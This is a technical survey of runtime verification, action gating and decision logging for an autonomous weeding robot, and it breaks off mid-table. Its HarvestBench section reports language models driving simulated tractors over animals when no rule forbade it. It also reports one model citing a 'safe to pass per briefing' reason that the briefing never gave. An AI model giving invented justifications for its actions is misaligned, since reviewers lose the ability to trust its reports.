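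Some verdicts are undecided only because not enough time has passed. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, points out that a monitor has to judge an execution from only its beginning. Suppose a rule requires the tools to stop within 0.5 seconds of a person coming closer than 8 m. If the tools are still turning after 0.3 seconds, the robot has neither kept nor broken the rule. The software should store "undecided" and add the final verdict later as a new entry, without overwriting the first.

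A rule without a deadline may never get a final verdict. No finite record can confirm or refute "after every stop, the robot eventually resumes work", because the robot might always resume later. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (Fischer, 2025) proposes a monitor that gives a prediction and a confidence score in such cases. Putting a deadline in the rule is simpler for an auditable record.

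The verdict should also be "undecided" if the lidar reading is too old, or if the software cannot match a detected person to any lidar points. The robot's gate determines whether the robot may continue after an undecided verdict.

### SHACL constraints over a graph of facts

Signal temporal logic suits rules about distances and times. Other rules depend on what things are and how they relate, such as whether an object is a person, which zone the robot is in, or who has permission to be there. A graph in RDF format can hold these facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (object 31, has type, Person). In 2017, W3C published the Shapes Constraint Language (SHACL) for checking these graphs.

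SHACL works with two graphs. The data graph holds the facts, and the shapes graph holds the rules. A *shape* selects certain entries in the data graph, its *focus nodes*, and lists constraints on them. The distance rule could look like this:

```
ex:KeepDistance
    a sh:NodeShape ;
    sh:targetClass ex:Person ;
    sh:property [
        sh:path ex:distance ;
        sh:minCount 1 ;
        sh:maxCount 1 ;
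        sh:minInclusive 8.0 ;
    ] .
```

The shape requires every entry of type Person to have exactly one distance, with a value of at least 8.0. Without the line "sh:minCount 1", a person with no recorded distance would pass, because there would be no value to check. The shape doesn't include the condition about the tools. The software could run the shape only while the tools turn, or the author could add "tools off" as an alternative inside the shape. The second option keeps the whole rule in one place, but the standard failure report then need not include the distance that failed.

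If the distance falls to 7.4 m, the result is a validation report. It contains "conforms: false" and, for each failure, the focus node, the property, the offending value, the type of constraint, the shape and a severity. These fields cover much of what a decision record should contain about a violation, but the report doesn't include a margin or allow an "undecided" verdict. A developer can add that verdict by running the check with both the lowest and the highest possible distance. If both pass, the rule is satisfied; if both fail, it is violated; if only the highest passes, the verdict is undecided.

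A passed check leaves much less evidence. The report contains "conforms: true" and no individual results, so a reader cannot tell which values the software compared. The report is the same if the data graph contains no person, because the shape then has no focus nodes, or if someone has deactivated the shape, a setting meant for reusing and debugging rules. If the robot labels a cyclist as a "rider", the shape applies only if the data graph also includes riders as a subclass of persons. The decision record therefore has to add the list of active shapes, the entries they selected and the values compared.

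*A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) deals with missing facts more carefully. Its checks cover how ROS 2 components are connected, and a query that returns nothing doesn't prove that a component is absent. The observer therefore keeps one set of established facts and a larger set of facts that it cannot yet rule out. If the weeding robot used this method, the presence of a person behind the machine would belong to the larger set as long as no sensor covered that area, and "Nobody within 8 m" would be undecided rather than satisfied.

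### An ontology-guided check on recorded images

In *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action*, De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman connect SHACL rules to a perception system and a path planner. The paper, prepared for a December 2025 workshop, appeared in February 2026. A neural network labels the regions of an image, and the software turns them into triples such as "robot inside restricted zone". Additional rules derive facts such as "near" for objects less than 0.5 m apart. Fourteen SHACL shapes then check the graph: five for spatial violations, four for motion limits such as acceleration and turn rate, and five for derived relations. For each violation, the software logs the broken constraint, the triples responsible and a change that would restore conformance.

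Checking the rules was fast. Queries averaged no more than 10 ms each and segmentation took under 200 ms per image, on a graphics processor in a cloud service. Planning took far longer. The researchers compared a standard planner with one that adds a cost for driving close to restricted zones:

| Measure | Standard planner | Clearance-aware planner |
|---|---|---|
| Mean planning time | 1,050 ms | 1,080 ms |
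| Minimum clearance | 4.2 pixels | 4.8 pixels |
| Average clearance | 6.7 pixels | 7.1 pixels |
| Violation rate | 11.8% | 11.8% |

Running segmentation, one query and planning in sequence would take up to 1.3 seconds, during which the weeding robot travels 1.9 m. The extra clearance of 0.6 pixels can't be converted to metres without the map's scale. It also prevented no violations, although the paper's introduction lists reduced safety violations among its results. De Gasperis and colleagues explain that they evaluated both planners on identical sets of trajectories and that the rules aren't sensitive to small geometric changes. They also report over 95% rule conformance, which is hard to reconcile with 11.8% violations unless the two percentages measure different things.

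A reviewer would need to know that one of the spatial tests is least sensitive when a small robot has driven deep into a large restricted zone. The test divides the area where the robot and the zone overlap by the area they cover together, and reports a violation if the result exceeds a threshold. A robot covering 100 pixels that stands entirely inside a zone of 10,000 pixels scores only 0.01, while a robot halfway into a zone of its own size scores 0.33. Dividing by the robot's own area would avoid this problem.

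The sample explanation is also incomplete. It describes a robot that entered a restricted zone at 1.28 m/s and suggests that slowing to 0.5 m/s would satisfy the constraint. But another of the paper's rules treats any robot inside a restricted zone as a violation, whatever its speed, so the slower robot would still break that rule.

The description of the test data is also unreliable. De Gasperis and colleagues describe GOOSE as 12 "indoor and semi-outdoor scenarios" at 30 frames per second, with about 25,000 annotated frames and the safety labels "safe", "caution" and "restricted", but elsewhere in the paper they refer to its "outdoor road scenes". Mortimer and colleagues designed the dataset for unstructured outdoor environments and recorded it with a modified Volkswagen Touareg. They list 10,000 labelled pairs of images and lidar scans, colour cameras running at 10 frames per second, and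 64 classes that include no safety labels. A later extension, *Excavating in the Wild* (2024), adds 5,000 frames from an excavator and a four-legged robot, for a total of only 15,000. It is therefore unclear where the safety labels came from or what the 11.8% means. No robot moved in the study, which is better evidence that SHACL checks can be fast than that they make a robot safer.

### What to store with each verdict

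A verdict of "satisfied" is of little use later unless a reviewer can repeat the comparison. Below are two entries for the weeding robot, one at the first detection and one 2.4 seconds later, if the robot has driven on and the person has stood still:

| Stored item | At 10:14:07.4 | At 10:14:09.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and version | Distance to people, version 3, with a digest of its text | The same |
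| Input values | 12.0 m; score 0.7; tool shaft turning | 8.4 m; score 0.7; tool shaft turning |
| Error bound and source | ±1 m, from the manufacturer's range test | The same |
| Margin | 4.0 m (3.0 to 5.0 m) | 0.4 m (−0.6 to 1.4 m) |
| Exceptions applied | None | None |
| Verdict | Satisfied | Undecided |
| Rule approved by | Farm safety manager, 2 May | The same |

The version matters because a rule may change between an incident and its review. If the farm later raises the limit to 10 m, a reviewer who uses the new rule would find a violation even though the robot followed the rule in force at the time. The approver's name helps the reviewer separate a faulty check from a faulty rule. If the software correctly applied a limit that was too short, the reviewer would next question the person who approved it.

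A robot can also load two versions of its rules by mistake. SHACL applies every constraint, so an old 10 m limit left beside a new 8 m limit would remain in force, and the robot would report violations at 9 m even though the new limit allows that distance. W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), still a working draft, treats a set of rules as invalid if it imports two versions of the same series. This would expose the mistake before the robot started work, if the rule authors had labelled the versions.

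### When rules conflict

Exceptions are the simplest kind of conflict, since a specific rule overrides a general one. *Autonomous Decision-Making with Incomplete Information and Safety Rules based on Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Vilchis-Medina, Godary-Déjean and Lesire, 2021) uses default logic to handle exceptions in a decision system for an underwater robot that films fish. A default has the form "if A is true and nothing contradicts C, conclude C". One default shuts the robot down when any safety sensor fails, but an exception for one particular sensor makes the robot surface instead. The software also checks each planned action before the robot carries it out. If the remaining energy is too low for the next action, the robot returns to the boat.

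The same logic can fill gaps in the robot's information. The underwater robot assumes its position estimate is accurate enough unless it has never received a satellite or acoustic signal. This lets it keep working with incomplete information, but the assumed value looks like an observation. A decision record should mark such values as assumed and list every exception that changed the outcome.

Default logic does not settle which of two equally firm rules the robot should break. Suppose the weeding robot must also stay out of the strip beside a footpath, and someone is walking towards the robot. If it stands still with its tools turning, it will break the distance rule by 1 m but stay 0.5 m outside the strip. If it backs away, it will meet the distance rule with 0.5 m to spare but enter the strip by 2 m.

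In signal temporal logic, joining the rules with "and" scores each option by its worst margin, which is −1 m for standing still and −2 m for backing away. A planner that maximises the margin would stand still with its tools turning near a person, because the formula counts a metre of violation equally under either rule. A fixed ranking that puts people first would make it back away. Developers could instead weight the violations. If a metre of violation counts five times as much under the distance rule as under the other, the penalties are 5 for standing still and 2 for backing away, so the robot backs away. If it counts only one and a half times as much, the penalties are 1.5 and 2, and the robot stands still. Because the ranking or weights can decide the outcome, they need a version and an approver, as the rules do.

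In this case the robot could also stand still and switch off its tools. Once the tools stop turning, the distance rule no longer applies and the robot breaks neither rule. Unless the record listed the alternatives the planner considered, a reviewer would not notice that this one was missing.

### Rules nobody wrote

A rule check compares the robot's behaviour only with the rules it was given, so if none of them covers animals, a robot that drives over a hare can produce a record in which every verdict is "satisfied". *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave in roughly this situation. Nine models each controlled two tractors on a simulated grid farm and made 7,201 decisions in all. When something blocked the route, the model could drive over it, swerve around it (usually using 2 units of fuel) or take a longer detour. Hitting a rock used 10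 units and damaged the tractor. Driving over an animal carried no penalty, and the instructions contained no rule about animals.

Every model avoided almost all the rocks. In one version of the instructions, the score depended only on deliveries and teamwork. Six models with a reasoning mode produced valid results in this version, and they drove over between 85% and 100% of the animals they met. A second version added "morality" to the score without defining it. Five of those six then drove over fewer than 6% of the animals, but the rate across all nine models ranged from 0.4% to 98.8%. When the researchers told two models that their treatment of animals counted towards the score, both models' rates fell below 1%.

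The results for the undefined criterion also depended on four points about driving controls that were left in the instructions from an earlier version of the game. Without them, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell from 18% to about 3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 39% to about 4%. Anyone reviewing such a decision would need the exact text of the instructions, including parts that seem irrelevant, and the exact model, which may not be possible to identify. Brazilek and colleagues note that their logs contain the model name they requested, but not which build answered.

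The safest model in the test, GPT-5.6 Terra, drove over only 3 animals in 712 encounters, all of them boars. In one case, its message to the other driver described the boar as "safe to pass per briefing". The briefing contained no such statement, only one that driving over things did not harm the tractor. A decision record should therefore require each reason to cite the identifier of a stored rule instead of free text, so that software could automatically reject a reason like this one.

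The experiment was a text-based game, and many of the models described it as one, so the rates are weak evidence about real tractors. But it shows how much can depend on whether someone thought to write a rule. One partial safeguard is to refuse a pass for anything the rules don't cover. In *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures*, an observed fact outside the agreed catalogue blocks a passing verdict. On the weeding robot, an object that no rule mentions would produce "undecided", and someone would have to decide whether it needs a rule. This could stop the robot constantly in a field full of stones, birds and loose plastic. It also wouldn't protect a nest hidden among the plants, because the software wouldn't detect it.

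## Deciding whether an action may start

A verdict has no effect until some component acts on it. On the weeding robot, that component is the gate, which holds each command from the planner until it has checked the verdicts and the evidence behind them. This works only if the planner has no other route to the motors. Some monitoring tools can also act as a gate. ROSMonitoring, for example, can reject a goal before the robot starts moving towards it.

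### The possible decisions

A rule check has three possible verdicts, but a gate needs at least four decisions, because an undecided verdict may call for another look or for a person. For the weeding robot they could be:

| What the gate finds | Decision | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The rule holds across the whole error range, and the sensor data are recent | Permission | Drives on with its tools turning |
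| The verdict is undecided, but new readings could settle it | Request to look again | Switches off the tools, slows down and takes new readings |
| The proposed action would break a rule | Refusal | Carries out a fallback action |
| Camera and lidar still disagree after a second look, or every option breaks a rule | Escalation to a person | Carries out a fallback action and calls the operator |

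Refusing a new manoeuvre doesn't stop the one already under way, so each refusal needs a fallback action. Requests to look again need a limit, because the robot could otherwise keep moving while it looks until it reaches a person. If the robot escalates the decision to an operator, the operator may not answer, so the fallback has to stay safe without a reply. The record of an escalation should include the question, the answer, who gave it and what that person could see.

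The gate can also end an action already under way if the permissions it grants expire. If permission to run the tools lasts 0.2 seconds and the gate renews it at every decision, the tools switch off after two missed renewals, even if the gate has crashed.

### Four checks in a fixed order

*CoreSense*, a September 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Zoe Li, specifies a gate for robots that consult their memory of earlier failures. A remembered episode can resemble the present situation but be out of date or concern a different object, so the gate treats every memory as a claim to be checked. Each claim has a subject, a value, a source, a time, a scope (the task and objects it applies to), a weight and a pointer to its origin. Two claims conflict if they concern the same thing within overlapping scopes but have incompatible values.

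The gate checks the claims in this order:

1. **Scope:** whether the claim applies to this task and object.
2. **Source:** which claim takes precedence. A current observation from an authoritative source can settle an older disagreement. A claim that a model has derived cannot silently override direct or historical evidence against it.
3. **Time:** whether the claim is still valid.
4. **Contradiction and support:** whether the remaining claims agree, and whether they are enough to justify the action.

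An action gets "proceed" only if it has enough support and no conflict. Stale or incomplete evidence leads to "re-observe", and an unresolved conflict with serious consequences leads to "abstain" or "escalate".

Suppose the weeding robot stopped yesterday for a coat on a post in row 14. Today it detects a person there, but based on its memory, the object could be the same coat. The memory passes the scope check because the row is the same, but today's detection takes precedence. The memory is also a day old, and a person may have arrived since. The gate would withhold permission without calling the operator. If it checked for contradictions first, it might call the operator about a conflict between "coat" and "person" that the source check could have settled, or even about a coat remembered from a different row.

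### Unsafe permissions and overblocking

A gate can err by permitting an action it should have withheld or by withholding a safe one, which is called overblocking. The unsafe permission rate is the share of cases calling for withholding in which the gate permitted the action, and the overblocking rate is the share of safe cases in which it withheld the action. The first rate means little without the second, because a gate that refuses every action has no unsafe permissions but 100% overblocking.

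Li reports both rates for several tests:

| Test | Unsafe permissions | Overblocking |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed cable benchmark, memory without gate | 20% | 0% |
| The same, with gate | 0% | 0% |
| BotFails labels and metadata, memory without gate | 40% | 20% |
| The same, with gate | 0% | 0% |
| Raw video, with gate | 0% | 100% |
| Raw video, second camera view and confidence threshold of 0.8 | 30% | 60% |
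| Recorded arm telemetry, protective stops | 0% | 36.1% |
| Recorded arm telemetry, grip loss | 16.7% | 69.7% |
| Simulated gripper, physical signals | 3.3% | 0% |
| Simulated gripper, physical signals and vision | 4.7% | 0% |

The first two tests mainly show that the software follows its own rules. The cable benchmark has 60 queries, made up of ten normal cases and ten for each of five problems, such as a missing detection or an outdated history. Permission should be withheld in all fifty problem cases. Each of the four versions without the gate permitted ten of those fifty, while the gated version permitted none and still let all ten normal cases proceed. BotFails contains recordings of real robots, but this test used only the labels and descriptions, so the gate never had to recognise a fault in an image. Li also created conflicts in 20 of the 40 faulty episodes by adding a false claim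 that all was normal.

The gate was of no practical use when it had to rely on images. Amazon's Nova Lite, a model that processes text and images, judged 22 of 40 BotFails episodes correctly from their frames, where guessing would average 20. With those judgments as input, the gate blocked all 20 normal episodes. The model's stated confidence was also a poor basis for permission. Li tried a version that could consult a second camera view and proceeded only if both judgments were "normal" with sufficient confidence. At a threshold of 0.8, it permitted 8 normal episodes but also 6 faulty ones, and every threshold from 0.6 to 0.9 gave the same decisions. A threshold of 0.95, chosen on 40 other episodes to keep unsafe permissions at 5% or less, again blocked every episode.

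A detector trained specifically on failures ranked episodes better, rating a faulty episode as riskier than a normal one about 78% of the time. But the threshold chosen from 12 calibration episodes still blocked every case in the final test, which had only 12 episodes.

The best result on real data came from recorded telemetry of a UR3 robot arm. A model using the arm's currents, speeds and temperatures blocked every case labelled as a protective stop, but it also blocked 36.1% of the safe cases. It permitted 61.9% of all cases, which implies that only about 3% were protective stops, so its success in blocking them may depend on few events. The same approach failed for grip loss. Motor telemetry would also help little with the weeding robot's distance rule, since a person 12 m away doesn't affect the motors.

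In the simulation, the check that used only physical signals let through 10 of 300 faults, and adding vision raised that to 14. Neither version blocked any of the 200 safe cases, so vision brought no benefit there. With vision, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe permissions runs from 2.8% to 7.7%, which extends above the 5% target.

Li wrote both the gate and its benchmarks, and acknowledges that this could bias the results. The software didn't control a physical robot, and the study doesn't cover what people do after an escalation.

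Even a low overblocking rate can make an outdoor robot impractical. If the weeding robot's gate wrongly refused 0.1% of its 36,000 hourly decisions, and these errors were spread evenly, the robot would stop unnecessarily every 100 seconds. Its operator might well switch the gate off. Overblocking is also harder to notice afterwards than an unsafe permission, because a refused action has no outcome to show whether it would have been safe. The robot has to keep the evidence behind refusals so that someone can judge them later.

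### The longest delay the example allows

In the raw-video test, Nova Lite took a median of 3.9 seconds per call. The weeding robot travels 5.8 m in that time. If it first detects a person at 12 m and drives on while it waits, it is 6.2 m away when the answer arrives and has already broken the 8 m rule. The slowest 5% of calls took 5.0 seconds or more, which would leave 4.4 m at most. If the person is walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, the gap shrinks to 0.7 m after 3.9 seconds. A second look added a median of 2.2 seconds.

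The longest acceptable delay *T* depends on how much distance the robot can afford to lose. During the delay, the gap shrinks at the robot's speed *v* plus the person's speed *u*. After the stop command, the robot rolls a further distance *b*, and the person keeps walking for the time *s* that the wheels and tools need to stop. With a measured distance *d*, a limit *D* and a range error of up to *e*, the robot keeps to the rule if

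(*v* + *u*)*T* + *b* + *us* ≤ *d* − *e* − *D*,

which gives

*T* ≤ (*d* − *e* − *D* − *b* − *us*) / (*v* + *u*).

Suppose the wheels and tools both take 1 second to stop. With steady braking from 1.5 m/s, the robot rolls another 0.75 m. The formula then gives these limits:

| Assumptions | Person stands still | Person walks towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distance, instant stop | 2.67 s | 1.38 s |
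| Exact distance, 1 s to stop | 2.17 s | 0.64 s |
| Range error up to 1 m, 1 s to stop | 1.50 s | 0.29 s |

Because a person may move, the robot's designers should allow no more than 0.29 seconds between the sensor capturing a frame and the stop command going out, including detection, the rule check and the gate. The sequence of segmentation, query and planning that De Gasperis and colleagues timed could take up to 1.3 seconds, which is fast enough only if the person is standing still. Looking up one memory through *CoreSense*'s cloud connection also took a median of 1.3 seconds. However, *Harness Robotic OS* (2026) reports that a four-legged inspection robot responded to obstacles in under 200 milliseconds at a residential property. Its design separates real-time control from the software's reasoning and memory.

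A slow model can still decide whether the robot may resume work, but the robot has to switch off its tools before it waits for the answer. Slowing down isn't enough, because a walking person covers 5.5 m in 3.9 seconds and could cross the 8 m limit even if the robot stood still.

### Writing the record before releasing the command

For any command that starts or continues a risky action, the gate should proceed in this order:

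1. It writes the evidence links, the verdicts, its decision and the intended command, all under one number.
2. It waits until the logger confirms that the entry is on the disk.
3. It releases the command.
4. The logger adds the outcome later as a new entry with the same number.

If the robot records a command before acting on it and the power then fails, the record contains a command with no outcome, and a reviewer knows what to look for in the motor data. If the robot acts first, a power failure could leave no record of why it acted. This is a realistic danger because a collision can cut the power. Writing the record first also fixes the stated reason before anyone knows the outcome. Software that assembled the entry a second later might cite a lidar scan taken after the decision.

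The confirmation has to come from the disk, because an operating system may hold new data in memory for several seconds before storing it. Waiting for the confirmation uses part of the permitted delay of 0.29 seconds. A 50-millisecond write would take about a sixth of it.

Commands to stop the robot or switch off its tools shouldn't wait for the disk. The gate should send them immediately and write the entry in parallel, even though a power failure might then erase the record of why the robot stopped.

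### When the logger fails

If the gate must store an entry before it permits an action, a full disk can stop the robot. General guidance for computer systems leaves the response largely to the operator. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces a security control from the US standards agency NIST that requires an alert within a period the organisation chooses when logging fails. The organisation may then have the system overwrite its oldest records, stop logging or shut down, or it may decide that the alert is enough. A stricter version requires a full or partial shutdown, or a mode with limited functions, unless a backup logger is available. The guidance in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure* allows organisations to decide that a logging failure isn't severe enough to justify a complete shutdown.

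In practice, one line in a configuration file may determine whether a machine keeps running when its audit disk is full or faulty. *Response to audit processing failure* (Hsiao and Wu, 2022), a draft guideline for industrial Linux systems, lists settings that range from ignoring the problem to halting the machine. It recommends suspending the audit log, but the accompanying example only sends a warning to the system log, which could be on the same full disk. Another example sends an email when 75 MB of space remain. A robot that stored ten 1 MB images per second would fill that space in 7.5 seconds.

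Aviation rules distinguish between starting a flight and continuing one. The US rule in eCFR's *Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders* allows a flight to continue as planned if a recorder fails after take-off. An airline may not begin an ordinary flight without a required recorder, but it may fly the aircraft somewhere for repair. Some non-commercial operators may fly for up to 15 days with a failed recorder if the maintenance records include the date of the failure and the aircraft has a placard informing the pilot.

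The weeding robot could follow the same principle, though it can usually stop working much sooner than an aircraft can land. If the logger fails before work begins, the gate doesn't let the tools start. If the logger fails during work, the robot switches off its tools, and the gate allows only the movements needed to reach a suitable place to wait. A small separate memory should store the time of the failure, the number of the last confirmed entry and what the robot did next. Without this, a reviewer might assume that nothing happened during an hour of lost records.

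### A verified safety agent on an inspection robot

The gate's software may also contain errors. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) keep the part that decides when to stop small enough to verify formally. They programmed a four-wheeled robot, the AgileX Scout Mini, for an inspection task in a nuclear facility. Ordinary navigation software plans the robot's route. A separate safety agent reads the lidar data and has a single rule, to stop immediately if an obstacle is within 5 cm. An interceptor between the navigation software and the motors forwards velocity commands until the agent requests a stop, then sends zero velocity instead.

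They verified the agent with a model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program. The property they proved was

□ (agent believes "too close" → ◇ agent believes "stopped").

The property omits the word "immediately" because the model checker could not express time limits. "Stopped" is also only a belief, which the agent adds right after sending the stop command, so the property would still hold if the brakes had failed. The test environment that supplies the agent's beliefs may have a more basic problem. In the code printed in the paper, it supplies "stopped" at random but never supplies "too close". Unless another part of the code supplies "too close", the property is true only because its condition never arises.

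Benjumea and colleagues modelled the interceptor in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. They proved that the model always outputs zero velocity while a stop request is active and otherwise passes commands through unchanged. The proof does not cover the Python program that runs on the robot, which may also differ from the model in how it resumes commands after a stop. The researchers write that commands resume when no new stop signals arrive, but in the model commands resume only after an explicit message cancels the stop.

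The interceptor allows actions unless the safety agent has requested a stop, so if the agent crashes before making that request, the navigation software keeps control of the motors. If permission instead expired unless renewed, a crash would stop the robot, but any lost message could also cause overblocking.

In a simulated nuclear waste store, the agent stopped the robot so often that the team had to adjust the route planner, and it still intervened several times afterwards. In an indoor laboratory, the team moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, sometimes while it was driving. The robot stopped every time, but the paper doesn't give the number of trials. The agent and the navigation software shared a computer and a lidar, so one faulty sensor could give both wrong data, although the team aims to separate them fully. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that the verification leaves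 out perception errors, message delays and uncertainty in the motors. The 5 cm rule would stop the weeding robot far too late, because that robot covers 5 cm in 33 milliseconds and needs 0.75 m to brake.

### When stopping is the wrong choice

Benjumea and colleagues also point out that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe, for instance if it has stopped near a hazard. This can easily happen outdoors. A weeding robot that stops on a farm track may be in the path of a tractor whose driver can't see it through the dust, and one that stops on a wet slope may slide. Hodge and Ryan (2025), in *Autonomous Robots in the Field*, list hazards for robots that inspect solar farms, including getting stuck or overturning on uneven ground. They also mention that vegetation around the panels can become dry and flammable, which makes it dangerous for a robot with an overheating battery to stop there.

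The right fallback depends on where the robot is and what still works. In the middle of a row, the weeding robot can switch off its tools and stand still. On the track, it may be safer to switch off the tools and drive slowly to the verge, but only if the robot can still detect people and knows its position. If its cameras have failed, stopping on the track and calling the operator may be less dangerous than moving. The record should include the reason for the fallback so that a reviewer can understand why a robot with a failed sensor kept moving.

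### Linking tasks to capabilities at a solar farm

The RAPTOR project aims to make this kind of choice systematic. According to the University of York's *Safe Outdoor Robotics in Complex Environments*, fixed safety thresholds and ready-made fallbacks have prevented outdoor robots from completing their tasks. RAPTOR's framework will instead link each task to the capabilities it requires and continuously assess whether those capabilities are reliable enough. When one of them, such as perception or communications, no longer is, the framework will switch the robot to a verified mode with reduced operation. A digital twin, a virtual copy running alongside the robot, will provide evidence of how well the robot is performing.

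To run its tools near people, the weeding robot would have to detect them from far enough away. Suppose dust reduces its detection range from 12 m to 10 m. A walking person covers 1.8 m during the 0.29-second delay and the 1 second needed to stop the tools. Adding the 8 m limit and the 1 m range error gives a required detection range of 10.8 m, even if the robot isn't moving. Driving more slowly would therefore not be enough, so the reduced mode would have to switch the tools off. The record could then name the lost capability and the measured detection range as the reason.

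RAPTOR's test site, a solar farm covering more than 1,400 square metres, is complete, according to Energy Live News' *York Uni powers up solar farm boosts robotic research* (2024). It includes panels on the ground and an array that follows the sun. The team is building a wheeled rig with solar panels for tests indoors and outdoors, is installing a 5G network, and plans field trials with a Clearpath Husky robot. In *Robotics, Artificial Intelligence, and Drones in Solar Photovoltaic Energy Applications*, a perspective paper on safety, the project's leader and co-authors (Olayiwola, Elsden and Dhimish, 2024) argue that international standards provide limited oversight of the hazards of robots at solar sites. The paper does not test the framework, and the project page describes what the framework is meant to do but gives no results, so it is still unclear how reliably it can detect a degraded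 capability or how often it would restrict a robot unnecessarily.

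## Following an action from command to outcome

A permission from the gate and a stored command show only what the robot was allowed and told to do. To find out what happened next, a reviewer needs the *execution trace*, the ordered record of what the software commanded, what the robot did and how the action ended. Outdoors, what the robot does can differ widely from the command, because it can slide, sink or spin its wheels even when the command is correct.

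### A stop on wet soil

Suppose the weeding robot is driving down a wet slope and detects a person standing 12 m ahead. The stop command goes out 0.2 seconds later, when the robot is 11.7 m from the person. On dry ground it would roll another 0.75 m and come to rest after 1 second. On this soil the wheels lock and the machine slides. With invented numbers, the trace could look like this:

| Step | Seconds after the command | Entry |
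|---|---|---|
| Command issued | 0 | Stop wheels and tools; intended stopping distance 0.75 m |
| Command accepted | 0.01 | Both motor controllers confirm |
| Actuator response | 0.2 | Wheels stop turning |
| Actuator response | 1.0 | Tool shaft stops turning |
| Measured motion | 3.0 | Machine comes to rest after 2.25 m |
| Outcome | 3.1 | Stopped 9.45 m from the person, 1.50 m farther on than intended |
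| Human intervention | 45 | Operator takes over by remote control and drives the robot off the slope |

*Deviation* is the difference between intended and measured behaviour. For the distance travelled since the command, it is

Δ(*t*) = *x*<sub>measured</sub>(*t*) − *x*<sub>intended</sub>(*t*).

If the sliding robot slows by only 0.5 m/s every second, the deviation grows as follows:

| Time | Intended distance | Distance by satellite positioning | Distance by wheel sensors | Deviation |
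|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.56 m | 0.69 m | 0.15 m | 0.13 m |
| 1 s | 0.75 m | 1.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 s | 0.75 m | 2.00 m | 0.15 m | 1.25 m |
| 3 s | 0.75 m | 2.25 m | 0.15 m | 1.50 m |

The last column uses the satellite position. If it used the wheel sensors, the final deviation would be −0.60 m, and the record would show a shorter stop than intended. Wheel sensors measure how the actuator responded, so a trace needs another source for the machine's motion. *The Rosario Dataset v2* (Soncini, Cremona and colleagues, 2025) lists the sensors of a real weeding robot in an Argentine soybean field. The robot's satellite receivers are accurate to about 2.5 m on their own and to 4 cm with corrections from a nearby base station. Much of the 2.5 m error changes slowly and would cancel out over a 3-second slide, but a reviewer couldn't rely on that.

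The slide also affects the distance rule. While the tools run down, the robot covers 1.25 m instead of 0.75 m. With a person walking towards it and a range error of up to 1 m, the longest acceptable delay before the stop command falls from 0.29 to 0.12 seconds. The robot's reaction time of 0.2 seconds would then be too long. A farm that reviewed its traces after rain could notice this before anyone got hurt, but only if the software had stored the intended stopping distance with the stop command, because the reviewer has to subtract it from the actual distance to measure the slide.

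A stuck robot produces the opposite deviation, because its wheels turn but it doesn't move. *FoMo* (Boxan, Jeanson and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier field test in which a robot got stuck in a mud pit that had been frozen in winter. The paper's own dataset covers 64 km of driving in a Canadian forest over a year, some of it at the limit of the vehicle's traction. It includes both wheel motion and positions from three satellite receivers, so researchers could use it to measure how large such deviations become.

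Software can also look for deviations while the robot drives. *runtime_integrity*, a forum post by the developer zc_Liu, describes a ROS 2 component placed between the navigation software and the motors. It records cases where velocity commands continue but the robot's motion no longer matches them. The post gives no test results and doesn't present the component as a replacement for an emergency stop.

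### One goal on five channels

For tasks that take time, such as driving to a point or weeding a row, ROS 2 has a form of communication called an *action*. One program, the client, sends a goal to another, the server, which carries it out. Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) specified how this works. An action uses two *topics*, which broadcast messages in one direction, and three *services*, which pair a request with a reply:

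| Channel | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Send goal (service) | The goal, and the server's decision to accept or reject it |
| Feedback (topic) | Progress reports while the action runs |
| Status (topic) | The state of each accepted goal, such as executing, cancelling or succeeded |
| Cancel goal (service) | A request to cancel one or more goals, and the reply |
| Get result (service) | The final status and any result data |

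The client gives each goal a unique identifier. If the weeding robot's planner sends the goals "weed row 14" and "weed row 15", the identifiers link each progress report and result to the correct row.

Not every message contains the identifier, however. In the sample output in ROS 2's *Recording and playing back data*, the reply accepting a goal contains only "accepted: true" and a time. To find out which goal the server accepted, a reader has to match the reply's client number and sequence number with those of the request. A log that kept only the content of each reply would show that the server had accepted one row and rejected another, but not which row it had accepted.

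The channels also keep their data for different lengths of time. By default, a program that subscribes late to the status topic gets only the latest state, so a recorder that starts in the middle of a row misses how the goal began. The server deletes each result after a set time. A "cancel" reply lists only the goals that the server will try to cancel, and the status and result later show whether it succeeded. Anyone who reads only the cancel channel could mistake an attempt for a completed cancellation.

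A machine may still be moving even when its status is "cancelled". The server may carry out shutdown steps before it reports the cancellation, but its programmer decides what counts as finished. If the weeding robot's server waited only for the wheels to stop turning, it would report "cancelled" after 0.2 seconds, when the robot still had more than 1.9 m to slide.

When Tomoya proposed adding action support in *Action Introspection & Rosbag2 Action Record/Replay Support*, ROS 2's standard recording tool could record services in the Jazzy release but not whole actions. The changelog on ROS Index dates the new feature to April 2025. The tool now stores all five of an action's channels under the action's name if the developer has turned on the introspection setting in the client and server. In ROS 2's example, a nine-second calculation produces 20 messages: nine on the feedback topic, three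 on the status topic, and four each for sending the goal and getting the result. Reviewers may still have trouble viewing the recorded messages. In the forum thread *Error reviewing Action Feedback messages in MCAP files*, a user of the Kilted release reports that two common viewers could not display the recorded feedback, and later adds that the next release will fix this.

### How ROSMonitoring rebuilds the life of a goal

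*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) extends the monitoring tool ROSMonitoring to actions. The user names the action once in a configuration file, and the tool generates a monitor and reroutes all five of the action's channels through it. The monitor adds the action's name, the goal's identifier and the step in the goal's lifecycle to each message. If a reply lacks the identifier, the monitor takes it from the matching request. It also keeps a list of accepted goals, with the time and whether a client or the monitor itself requested cancellation.

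The monitor can store these events for later analysis or send each one to a separate program, the *oracle*, which checks it against the rules. In the second case, the monitor holds the message until it has the verdict. What it does after a violation depends on the message:

| Message that breaks a rule | Reaction of the monitor |
|---|---|
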